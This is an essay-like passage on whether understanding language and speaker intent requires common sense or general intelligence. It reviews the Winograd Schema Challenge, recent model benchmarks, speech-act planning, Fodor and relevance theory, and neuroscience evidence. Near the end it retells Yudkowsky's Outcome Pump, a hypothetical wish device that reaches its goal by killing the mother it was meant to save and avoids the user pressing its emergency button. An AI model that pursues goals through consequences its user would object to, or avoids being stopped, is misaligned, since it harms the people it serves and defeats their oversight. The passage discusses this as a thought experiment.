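The converse argument assumes that text is an adequate medium for common sense. Researchers have partly tested this by recasting different tasks in a single format. The best-known such format is textual entailment, in which a system reads a text and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. In 2018, GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, included sentences like Winograd's in this form. For example, a system might read the sentence about the councilmen and judge whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence.

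The format can accommodate so much because it defines "follows" broadly. Researchers told participants that one sentence entails another if a typical reader would infer that the second is most likely true. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that this goes well beyond logical entailment. Most readers of a report that Munch's *The Scream* has been recovered would infer that the painting is worth more than $1,000, though the report doesn't logically imply it. If entailment covers everything a typical reader would conclude, it already includes common sense. Recasting a commonsense question as an entailment question then proves as little as Yampolskiy's rewording of every problem as a question in a Turing test.

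Kocijan and colleagues mention an even more artificial case, a proposal to write brainteasers as pronoun problems. In one, Miss Marple hears four girls' statements about a missing jewel, learns that only one is true, and "smiled to her". A system that could always identify "her" in such problems would have to be good at logic puzzles, but a reader can follow this story without solving the puzzle. Similarly, any commonsense problem can be posed as a question-answering task, but only because the task requires answering the question as well as understanding it.

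A real system that can do a task may also fail when the task is recast, even though a perfect solver would do equally well in either format. In 2018, systems based on the early language model BERT did no better on the entailment version of Winograd's sentences than a program that always gave the most common answer. The examples proved much easier when researchers turned them back into pronoun questions, and by June 2019 a system that did this scored 89 percent.

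Finally, deciding what to put into words takes some common sense. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that picks up a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. A text-only system could advise against pouring the wine if someone told it about the cockroach. But most of the problem is noticing the cockroach and seeing why it matters, and whoever told the system would already have done both.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

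In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed using sentence pairs like Winograd's to test whether machines understand language. The sentences in each pair, called a Winograd schema, differ by only a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Test-takers get one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and have to say what the pronoun refers to. A strategy that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, scores 50 percent on average, while people score about 95 percent.

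Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude pairs that a machine could solve by matching words. If some women stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", "they" must be the women, since pills can't be pregnant. If a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it was going so fast", a machine can guess that "it" is the racecar because racecars are often associated with speed. With such pairs excluded, they argued, a system could beat guessing only by working out what was going on, which they believed would take commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else. Their strongest claim was that anything that passed would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense", though they settled for saying that it would behave in a way that shows thinking in people. In *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, Bennett concluded that resolving a single schema required a rich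 set of categories, detailed commonsense knowledge and special methods of inference.

Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58 percent. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 sentences came in 2018, at 57.1 percent. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. In November another group reached 90.1 percent with the language model RoBERTa.

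Davis and Morgenstern, two of the Challenge's three designers, joined Kocijan and others in declaring it defeated. They concluded that it had been a mistake to treat commonsense knowledge and reasoning as prerequisites for resolving pronouns. They had assumed that machines would need common sense for this task because people use it. A model trained for the test might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the Challenge would attract clever techniques that avoided the problem of understanding.

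### Shortcuts or acquired knowledge

The models may have scored highly by exploiting statistical patterns that happen to point to the right answers, as the designers concluded, or by picking up the relevant knowledge from their training text.

The paired design gives the second explanation some support. A score of 90.1 percent on 273 sentences means 27 errors. Even if every error fell in a different pair, the system still got both sentences right in about 109 of roughly 136 pairs. So it usually changed its answer when the key word changed.

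A simple association could sometimes have produced the same change. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences in the set that a system could solve using word statistics. For instance, when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, roofs are far more often associated with repairs than trees are. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 percent, so any shortcut that explains a score of 90 percent must be subtler.

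Elazar and colleagues proposed three explanations for the apparent progress: lax scoring, patterns that remained in the data despite efforts to remove them, and knowledge leaking in from the training text. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. But Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis covered systems trained on labelled examples of the task, not the later successes of models trained only on ordinary text.

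Another concern is that later models may have been trained on the test itself. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2 percent of the Challenge's sentences appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. It also reviews earlier experiments in which models did worse when researchers swapped the positions of the two candidates, changed the tense, substituted synonyms, or replaced the candidates with ones that made the wrong answer look more likely.

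Gevers and colleagues ran their own test on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems that its creators had filtered to remove exploitable patterns. People score 94 percent on it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023. The researchers paraphrased the problems so that the missing word came last, and all ten models in their main comparison did worse. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, fell from 78 to 70 percent. Memorisation explained little of the drop, since few of the original problems had appeared online. But moving the missing word also changed how the researchers computed each model's choice, and people might find some of the new sentences harder too, as Kehler's example suggests.

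Neither explanation accounts for all the results. If the models had only memorised answers or matched words, their scores should have fallen close to 50 percent on fresh wording. The best two of the ten still scored 70 and 68 percent, although the other eight fell to between 53 and 62 percent. But anyone who understood why the trophy didn't fit would rarely get the answer wrong because a word had been replaced with a synonym.

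### Common sense in current models

In more recent tests, models give practical advice. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that even the answer "drive" proves little, because a model might favour driving in general. Like Levesque, they used pairs of questions. In the second version, the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is the better choice.

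They tested ten models on 100 such pairs, each with a hidden requirement that applied in one version and not in the other. Human raters chose the option that met the requirement in 96.5 percent of cases where it applied and 9.8 percent where it didn't. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 100 and 18 percent, so it missed almost no requirements but acted on absent ones nearly twice as often as the raters did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99 and 12 percent, was the only model that separated the two versions better than the raters did, and the difference was slight. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the pairs.

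They also tested how distance affected the recommendations of seven models with publicly available parameters, varying it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. Each model's preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, but was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. The need for the car affected these models' recommendations, but a short distance could outweigh it.

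Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found a similar gap between having knowledge and applying it. They gave 12 models 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and padded them with figures that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined in 54.8 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues had selected requests that made a strong model fail, so the result does not measure how often models make this mistake in everyday use.

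They then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the original task. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct, so the models clearly had the knowledge in those cases. The follow-up did not cover cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 29 to 60 percent of these models' original answers. But the models probably had some of the knowledge in those cases too, because the two models that were also told to check first whether the task was feasible scored substantially higher on the full set.

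Other tests find the same unevenness. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, put 100 commonsense brainteasers to eight models, ten times each. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 80.3 percent, and even the top models sometimes got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Models trained to reason at length are uneven too. Someone who hears "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn" usually assumes that they won't be paid otherwise, which doesn't follow in formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that these models perform almost perfectly where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but agree with everyday reasoning much less where the two differ.

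*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) bears more directly on whether common sense and language understanding go together. It tested people and language models on ambiguous Turkish sentences, such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Native speakers strongly favoured the more plausible reading, in which the fashion model ran. In the three language models tested, plausibility had only weak, inconsistent or reversed effects. The largest of the three had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

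Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models on four commonsense tests and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. If all of these relied on one ability, the models should have ranked similarly on each. Their rankings were similar on tasks about false beliefs and physical changes, but not reliably so on tasks about indirect requests or what speakers imply. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation was statistically significant. However, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected with only 23 models, and the models were older, with at most 72 billion parameters.

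### Which claim survives for this pair

The claim that language understanding and common sense are equivalent has the least support. Nobody could have turned the systems that resolved pronouns in 2019 into general commonsense reasoners with a little extra work. In the other direction, recasting a problem as a question yields an equivalence only if "understanding" the question includes knowing the answer.

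The timing claim is wrong for the Challenge, since machines reached human-level scores while their common sense was unreliable at best. For language in general, it is hard to tell whether language understanding or common sense came first, because developers have been improving both in the same models.

A limited version of the claim that language understanding requires common sense still holds. The designers were wrong that a high score on a fixed set of pronoun problems requires common sense. But Bar-Hillel's sentence has endless variants, with any container and any object. A system that reliably interprets all of them must respond correctly to relative size, and it is hard to see how it could do so without knowing, in some form, how big things are. It need not store or learn that knowledge as people do.

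Language understanding depends on common sense, but the reverse is not true, since children learn a good deal about which objects fit inside others before they can talk. This dependence also falls well short of making language understanding AI-complete, since a system could know the size of every household object and still be unable to plan a project or prove a theorem.

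## Whether understanding a speaker takes general reasoning

A listener can know every word in a sentence, and all the relevant facts about household objects, and still miss what the speaker means. "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about the listener's reach, but at dinner it is nearly always a request to pass the salt. A guest who says "yes" and goes on eating has missed the request. Linguists use the term "pragmatic inference" for the step from a sentence's literal meaning to what the speaker means by it. Intent includes speaker meaning, so if pragmatic inference takes general reasoning, faithful intent inference does too.

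Indirect requests are the most obvious case, but Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, makes the stronger claim that "nothing that is communicated is wholly encoded". He imagines three people at Cambridge station, waiting for a train due at 5:25. At 5:21 Peter, who expects the worst of the railway, says that no doubt it's late again. At 5:24 Mary hears the train coming, calls him a real seer and adds, "Indeed it's late!" At 5:26 a controller with a stopwatch sees the train stop and says, "It's late!" All three are talking about the same train and timetable, but Mary is teasing Peter, and only the controller would count a single minute as late. A listener can't tell any of this just from knowing the English word "late".

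### Reconstructing the speaker's plan

In the late 1970s James Allen, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault worked out how a machine might take this step. They treated an utterance as an action like any other, and understanding it as identifying the plan it belongs to. In a planning program, each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A planner starts from a goal, finds an action with the right effect and then looks for ways to satisfy its preconditions. A listener works in the other direction, from an observed action to the goal behind it.

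Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, apply this to the salt. Slightly simplified, the listener reasons as follows:

1. The speaker has asked whether I can reach the salt, so the speaker wants to know whether I can.
2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true, so the speaker probably wants me to be able to reach the salt.
3. Being able to reach it is a precondition of reaching it, so the speaker probably wants me to reach it.
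4. If I reach it, I will have it.
5. Having it is a precondition of passing it, so the speaker probably wants me to pass it.

The listener also assumes that the speaker intended these inferences. As in Grice's definition of speaker meaning, this intention makes the utterance a request and not just a clue to what the speaker would like.

None of these steps is logically valid. For example, someone who asks whether a thing is true may be hoping it is false. The program therefore rates the possible plans. If an utterance supports several incompatible conclusions, the program splits the rating among them. It also lowers a plan's rating if the plan contains an action the person cannot perform, or one whose effects already hold. This last rule explains why "Do you have the salt?" works as a request when the salt is in plain view by the listener's plate. The speaker already knows the answer, so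 a plan to find it out gets a low rating.

The theory also wrongly predicts that some ordinary questions will be taken as requests. "Are you able to reach the salt?" should lead through the same five steps, but people normally take it as a question. Perrault and Allen admitted that they saw no obvious way to block the inference without making the ratings depend on the sentence's wording. Listeners evidently know some conventions about English phrases as well as how to reason about goals. Their interpretation also depends on what they expect in the situation. If an interviewer asks each job applicant "Can you write a sort/merge?", the applicants take it as a question about their ability.

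Allen built the theory into a program that played the clerk at a railway station's information desk. Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* explains how the clerk gets from "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" to the answer "Yes, at 3:15". Taken literally, the question means that the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time. From this the clerk infers that the passenger wants the clerk to know it, then that the passenger wants to be told it, and finally that the passenger wants to know it. The clerk then looks for obstacles in the passenger's plan that the passenger can't easily overcome alone, such as not knowing the departure time, and removes them.

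A helpful clerk might give the time whether or not the passenger meant to ask for it, but the passenger's intent matters when the clerk can't give it. If the passenger only wanted a yes or no, "no" is a complete answer, but if the question was an indirect request, the clerk should give an explanation.

The information desk also shows how much a listener can infer from very few words. Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, consider a passenger who says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The clerk assumes that everyone at the desk wants either to board a train or to meet one. The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and the passenger must want to board it. The passenger already knows the time but probably not the platform, so the clerk answers "Gate 8". If the passenger instead asks "When is the Windsor train?",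 the clerk can't tell whether the train is going to Windsor or coming from there. The clerk adopts the goal of finding out, asks "The train to Windsor?" and gives the time once the passenger says yes. On a very small scale, this meets the standard for faithful intent inference, since the clerk works out the intent when the evidence settles it and otherwise asks.

The program works because the clerk has only two goals to choose between. Perrault and Allen described the domain as real but limited enough to keep conversations short and directed at a few goals. Like the DWIM command on the Lisp Machine, the program shows that inferring intent from a fixed list of goals does not take general intelligence. Extending the list is the difficult part. A program that handled the server request in the same way would need to represent what people want from servers and which of those purposes a deletion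 would defeat. Perrault and colleagues ran into problems long before that point. They expected difficulty going beyond a few utterances until they understood how people change the subject. They could not represent promises without first representing obligations, or warnings without some notion of danger.

They also left the puzzle of a shady businessman whose secretary tells him that the tax authority is on the phone. He replies, "I'm not here." His statement is false, perhaps even nonsensical, but the secretary knows at once what to do. Working that out from first principles would take some knowledge of tax inspectors, telephones and evasive employers.

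### Fodor's case that interpretation draws on everything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied the best argument that this kind of knowledge has no boundary. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) defines a mental module as an inference system that is "encapsulated", meaning that it can use its current input and its own database, but not everything else the person knows. In his main example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has just measured both, so the visual system must not have access to the measurement.

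Fodor thought that perception, including the perception of speech, depends largely on modules, but that thinking does not. Thinking brings together information from unrelated subjects, and Fodor compared it in this respect to scientific discovery, where a fact from one field can overturn a theory in another. In his 1983 book, he called this property of belief formation "isotropy", meaning that anything people already know may be relevant when they decide what to believe.

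An argument that interpretation takes general intelligence can start from there:

1. To find out what a speaker wants, a listener has to settle on a belief about why the speaker said those words.
2. Anything the listener knows may turn out to be relevant to that belief.
3. So a system restricted to a database chosen in advance cannot interpret every speaker reliably.
4. A system that can bring whatever it knows to bear on any question has general reasoning.

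Many researchers accepted something like the first two steps. According to Mazzarella (2016), in *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance*, researchers until recently usually assumed that pragmatic abilities belong to a central system that is not encapsulated.

The server example supports step 2. Suppose the client is disputing an invoice, or Monday is a public holiday, or the colleague who left has since died and the family has asked for the photographs in the home folder. Each of these facts could change what the team lead would accept, and nobody designing an assistant would have put all three on a list of things to check.

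Step 3 depends on how reliable the assistant must be. Isotropy means that any fact *may* matter, but it doesn't imply that unexpected facts often do. An assistant with a large fixed store of knowledge about offices might interpret 95 requests in 100 correctly and fail only when something unusual came up. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks that require high reliability.

Step 4 is the weakest. Encapsulation limits the information a system can use, whereas general capability concerns the tasks it can perform. An assistant could draw on everything known about weddings and audits without being able to film a wedding or conduct an audit. A defender of this step can reply that information is not enough. To see that an audit in March rules out deleting logs now, the assistant has to reason about what auditors do with logs, and it would need to reason equally well about whatever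 subject came up next. This reply shows that reliable interpretation takes *some* reasoning about almost any subject, but not how deep that reasoning has to go.

### A mechanism dedicated to comprehension

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory, also treated interpretation as a job for general reasoning at first, but later changed their minds. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, they argue that people have a mechanism dedicated to comprehension, which is a specialised part of their wider ability to work out what others think and want. Sperber and Wilson call it a module in a looser sense than Fodor's, meaning an autonomous mechanism for a particular task that need not be sealed off from the rest of what a person knows.

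Sperber and Wilson's main reason is that the usual way of explaining behaviour doesn't work for speech. If a man shoots an arrow at a deer, an observer can identify an effect he would have wanted, a dead deer, and conclude that he intended it. But the effect a speaker wants is usually for the listener to recognise the speaker's intention, so the listener can't identify the effect first and infer the intention from it. A person can also do only so many things at any moment but can say almost anything, and listeners regularly understand remarks they had no way of anticipating. Two-year-olds understand much of what people say, although they fail the standard tests of whether a child knows that someone else holds a false belief. Sperber and Wilson doubt that children this young could communicate using only a general ability to explain behaviour.

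The dedicated mechanism relies on a regularity in how people communicate. In relevance theory, information is more relevant to someone the more it improves their beliefs or plans and the less effort it takes to process. Anyone who speaks to another person is asking for attention, so the listener can presume that the utterance is at least relevant enough to be worth processing, and as relevant as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow.

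This lets the listener follow a simple procedure, considering interpretations in the order they come to mind and stopping at the first one that is relevant enough. In Sperber's example, Carol says "It's late" to John. The thought that it is time to go home comes to mind easily and tells him something worth knowing, so he stops there, without listing every schedule by which something might be late. Logic doesn't guarantee that the easiest relevant interpretation is the true one, but Sperber argues that it usually is, because a competent and well-meaning speaker chooses words that will bring the right interpretation to mind first.

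Chiappe and Kukla (2011), in *Context selection and the frame problem*, object that this account assumes what it is supposed to explain. John thinks of going home, and not of the lateness of the Roman Empire, because his mind already retrieves the facts that matter. The account therefore presupposes an ability to find what is relevant, which Fodor thought nobody understood. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Relevance theory explains when a listener can stop searching, but finding the right context depends largely on the order in which ideas come to mind. Its proponents claimed only that studying comprehension could shed some light on Fodor's problem, not that they had solved it.

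The two views explain different parts of the server request. The assistant might take "the server" to be the machine that has been sending full-disk warnings, and "free up" to mean clearing out things nobody needs. These readings come to mind easily and give the assistant something useful to do, and it can reach them without consulting everything it knows. So far the relevance procedure describes the task well.

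But that procedure recovers only speaker meaning, which doesn't include unstated limits such as sparing the client's footage. To find those limits, the assistant has to work out what else the lead would insist on, and the disputed invoice or the family's photographs might be relevant. Fodor's description fits this part of the task better. Even if a dedicated mechanism exists exactly as Sperber and Wilson describe it, this part of intent inference could still depend on general reasoning.

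The procedure may also work less well for machines than for people, because it depends on the speaker predicting what will come to the listener's mind first. The lead can do this for a colleague who sits beside her, but she may not be able to do it for an AI assistant that has spent the morning on a different server. Sperber describes more careful strategies than the one John uses. A cautious listener allows for the speaker's mistakes and looks for the meaning the speaker would have expected to be obvious. If nobody has told the lead that the team acquired a second server last week, a cautious assistant infers that she must mean the old one, but to do that it has to keep track of what she knows.

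### What comes apart in people

If understanding speakers were just general reasoning applied to speech, people who are better at one should also be better at the other. Experiments, studies of brain injuries, and brain scans give some evidence on this, though most of it concerns small, well-defined tasks.

People do not need words to make pragmatic inferences. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, ran six online experiments with 231 adults in the United States. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One held an unfamiliar toy, and the other held a toy of the same kind and a toy of a different kind. The animal turned to the table with two toys and wanted one of them. If it had wanted the kind on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only that toy, so it probably wanted the other kind. In the first experiment, participants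 chose that toy about 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their choices did not differ reliably depending on whether the animal named the toy, pointed, or only looked.

The inference also depended on what the animal knew. When a barrier hid the other table from the animal, or the toy there appeared only after the animal had turned, participants chose at about chance level. In the ordinary version of that experiment, they chose the expected toy 67 percent of the time, which is only modest evidence that their choices differed from chance. These results show that the inference is not part of decoding language. Whether it comes from general reasoning or a dedicated mechanism remains open, because Sperber and Wilson's mechanism also covers gestures, such as tapping a listings magazine to suggest an evening out.

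Another experiment tested whether people could be using something much simpler than reasoning about each other's minds. In the Tacit Communication Game, two players share a board of nine squares, and only the sender knows where both tokens should end up. She has five seconds to move her own token in a way that shows the receiver where to put his and which way to turn it, and neither may speak. Senders often pause on the receiver's square, and many invent a "wiggle" to indicate direction. In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) analysed how senders changed their signals after a receiver's mistake, using data from 46 people who played 80 rounds in pairs. The changes were too specific to come from simple rules triggered by an error, and fitted better with senders considering what the receiver had believed. However, this is evidence about producing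 signals, and interpreting them might be easier.

Willems, Varley and colleagues (2011) had four people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, play the same game. The four could still design signals for a partner and understand the partner's signals. Reasoning can also survive without grammar. Varley and Siegal (2000) described a man who had lost most of his grammar but passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding false beliefs. Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with similar damage who could not reliably use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could do arithmetic, including problems with nested brackets.

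Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located the language regions in each participant individually and found that they responded little or not at all to music or to arithmetic, memory and attention tasks. Diachek, Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 experiments with 481 people to test whether the brain network that supports demanding tasks of all kinds also helps with ordinary comprehension. That network responded mainly when participants had to do something extra, such as answer questions about the sentences. Shain, Fedorenko and colleagues (2023) tested in 151 people whether the language regions also support reasoning about other people's thoughts. The regions were more active during stories about false beliefs than during comparison stories, but this was largely because the sentences themselves differed, and the effect did not appear in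 a task without words.

These scans are better evidence of how people decode sentences than of how they work out what a speaker wants. Van Ackeren and colleagues (2012) tested something closer to the salt example. Participants heard remarks such as "It is hot here" along with a picture. With a picture of a window, the remark is an indirect request to open it, while with a picture of a desert it is just an observation. The indirect requests activated much of the mind-reading network, as well as areas involved in planning movements. So although the networks are distinct, understanding a hint seems to use several at once.

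Autism provides evidence from the opposite direction, since many autistic people have high general ability and still find some kinds of indirect communication difficult. Sperber and Wilson cite a well-established link between understanding irony and reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks. In a study by Deliens and colleagues (2018), 24 autistic adults understood indirect requests as well as a matched group did, but had marked trouble with irony. The researchers suggested that a listener can often understand an indirect request from their own point of view, whereas irony requires attention to the speaker's. If so, an indirect request such as "Can you reach the salt?" is a poor test of whether a person or machine can track another person's beliefs.

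Differences among people in the general population suggest that pragmatic skill has several parts. Floyd, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) gave 376 people an eight-hour battery of 20 tasks, then repeated the study with another 400. After they controlled for general cognitive ability, the results fell into three clusters: social conventions (including indirect requests and irony), tone of voice, and causal inferences from knowledge of the world. Because this control removes the contribution of general ability, the study shows that pragmatic skill involves more than general ability, but not that the two are independent. The clusters fit the server example quite well. It takes a grasp of social conventions to recognise that the lead is asking for a clear-out, and a causal inference to realise that deleting the only copy of the footage would leave the client with nothing.

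### From human minds to machines

People are physical systems, so if a person can have one ability without another, a machine could in principle too. Evidence from humans can therefore count against claims that two abilities must always go together. The autism findings, for example, suggest that a machine with strong general reasoning would not necessarily understand every kind of indirect speech.

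Refuting the prerequisite claim with human evidence would require people who reliably understand instructions on any subject but reason poorly about most things. People with aphasia don't fit this description, because aphasia damages language and often leaves reasoning intact. Small children come closer, since they infer what adults mean long before they can reason like adults, but the adults are mostly talking about food, toys and bedtime. Like the railway clerk, children show that someone with limited reasoning can infer intent when the range of likely goals is small.

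The lack of a human counterexample is weaker evidence in the other direction, because human brains are only one design and a machine might combine abilities that never occur together in people. The men in the aphasia studies had used language for decades before their injuries, and presumably learned much of what they knew through it. Their reasoning survived the loss of grammar, but this does not show that a machine could acquire the same knowledge without language.

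A system made of separate parts can still be general. The brain has distinct networks for language, reasoning and inferring what others think, and a person with all three is generally capable. An assistant might likewise use one component to parse the lead's message, another to model what she knows and a third to predict the effects of deleting a file. The assistant's competence would still depend on what those components could do together.

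## Whether following any instruction implies being able to do anything

A more direct argument leaves aside how people understand one another and starts from the instructions:

1. People can phrase any task as an instruction.
2. A system that reliably follows instructions does what they mean.
3. So a system that reliably follows any instruction can do any task.

The first premise is close to true. "Prove this conjecture" and "design a quieter jet engine" are short, clear sentences. But "follows" is ambiguous, because following an instruction involves both inferring what it asks for and carrying it out. If "follows" covers both parts, the second premise assumes a system that can already do whatever anyone asks, and the conclusion repeats that assumption. If it covers only inference, nothing in the argument shows that the system can carry anything out. An assistant told to prove a conjecture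 may know exactly what the mathematician wants, including the unstated rule that the proof can't assume the conjecture, and truthfully answer that it can't find a proof. To give that answer, the assistant needs some knowledge of its own limits, but this is a much weaker requirement than being able to find the proof.

### Programming from a plain description

Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about programming, which he defines as turning a plain-language description into code that meets all its "implicit and explicit requirements". In his example, students assigned to write a tic-tac-toe program are not told that it should reply in less than a minute, but they infer this from common sense absorbed from their culture.

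Yampolskiy shows that programming is AI-hard by reducing the Turing test to it. For each remark the judge makes, someone asks the programming system for a program that replies as an average person would, attaching the conversation so far in case the remark is ambiguous. Running these programs passes the test. But programming is not AI-complete on his definitions, because it includes assignments that people aren't known to be able to complete, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test. He wrote in 2012 that no software could program outside narrow domains. Language models now do so routinely, but the problem as he defines it includes program descriptions of any difficulty.

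The proof relies on the difficulty of carrying out an instruction. Any computer science student can understand "write a program that passes the Turing test," but to write a program that answers the judge as a person would, the system has to come up with a humanlike answer or build something that can. The proof doesn't use the implicit requirements, which are the part of Yampolskiy's definition that concerns intent, so it would still hold if every description listed its requirements in full.

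### A physicist's secretary

People often understand instructions for work they could not do themselves. Suppose a physicist asks a secretary to move Thursday's group meeting to "after the beam time". The secretary knows that beam time is a booked slot on a particle accelerator and that the group will have been up all night, so the secretary moves the meeting to Monday rather than the next morning. If the physicist writes "I need this integral by Friday", the secretary also understands the request, and can say that they can't do it but will ask one of the physicist's students. Handling such requests for twenty years would not teach the secretary to do the physics.

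Other requests do take some physics to interpret. If the physicist says "Send the referees the draft without the sign error", the secretary might identify the draft by its date. If both drafts have the same date, only someone who can follow the calculation can tell which is correct, so the secretary would ask. Even then, interpreting the request takes less physics than writing the paper did, since spotting a known error is easier than deriving the result.

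The secretary example shows that someone can interpret instructions reliably without being able to carry them out, which defeats the argument from universal instructions. But it doesn't refute the prerequisite claim, because secretaries have general intelligence. They can plan a journey, calm an angry visitor and learn a new accounting system, and some of that breadth may make them good at interpreting requests.

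### Consequences the speaker would object to

A stronger argument for the prerequisite claim does not depend on execution:

1. Intent includes limits that the person would insist on but did not state.
2. Whether a plan crosses those limits often depends on its consequences, including some that the person hasn't thought of.
3. So to know whether a plan is what the person meant, an assistant must foresee the consequences they would object to.
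4. For open-ended tasks, those consequences may lie in any field.
5. So faithful intent inference takes foresight in every field, which only a generally capable system has.

In the server example, the assistant might move old home folders to cheap storage abroad and break a data-protection law. It might compress a database on the day the payroll runs, or order a second-hand disk array that overloads the wiring in the server room. The team lead would say "of course not that" to all of these plans, but an assistant that knew only about files could not see what is wrong with them.

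*Using computers to find a cure*, a post on LessWrong, separates this kind of foresight from understanding the sentence. Someone who says "cure cancer" may never have considered how a cure might kill everyone, in which case a listener can't find that possibility by reconstructing the speaker's thoughts. The post calls finding such connections "a separate very different, and very difficult problem".

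That suggests an objection to step 3. The lead's limits are simple when stated generally: don't break the law, don't lose anything that people need, and don't stop anyone from being paid. A system could list these without knowing anything about disks or wiring, and working out which plans would breach them could count as part of execution. Separating intent inference from execution this way is reasonable for a system that only reports what people want. But an assistant that acts has to decide whether a particular deletion falls within the lead's request, and it can't do that from the general list alone.

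### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a well-known illustration of unforeseen consequences. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads. The device can't process English, so the user must specify outcomes in terms of what its sensors can detect.

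The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The user holds up a photograph so the device can identify her, then sets it to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, and is strongly biased toward outcomes in which nobody presses it. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

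Even if the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might leave the building by falling from a window and breaking her neck. Human rescuers would never consider such plans, so the wish seems safer than it is. The user also cares about much more than whether she survives, including her burns, her state of mind and the life of anyone who rescues her. Adding exceptions one at a time would eventually produce a table of the user's judgements about every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

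In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding human values. He pointed out that the example isn't about an AI. Its point is that human values are algorithmically complex, meaning that even their shortest complete description would be long. This matters for what designers would have to get an AI to *want*, not for what it could predict or understand.

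In the comments, Matthew Barnett replied that the essay still portrays specifying what people want as difficult, and that language models have made this easier because they can evaluate outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that the essay shows only that "crisp physical predicates", such as distance from a building, don't express what someone wants, and Barnett did not dispute that.

The essay helps explain what intent inference involves, though it doesn't show that the task takes general intelligence. The Outcome Pump doesn't understand its user, so the user has to anticipate every bad way it could reach the goal. An assistant that infers intent has to do that instead. It has to know that a gas explosion would kill the mother, and that her child would not want that. The child's wishes are obvious, so most of the difficulty is in predicting what would happen.

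Another commenter's example suggests that knowing someone's "entire morality" is unnecessary. A genie asked for a long life might have to choose between 200 years with a 20 percent chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 percent chance. It could easily guess the person's preference wrong, but they would hardly mind. They would mind very much if it turned them into a fungal colony, but that is easy to predict. Mistakes about hard-to-predict preferences often matter little. An assistant can therefore do well with fairly rough knowledge of people's values, though it still has to predict what its actions will cause.

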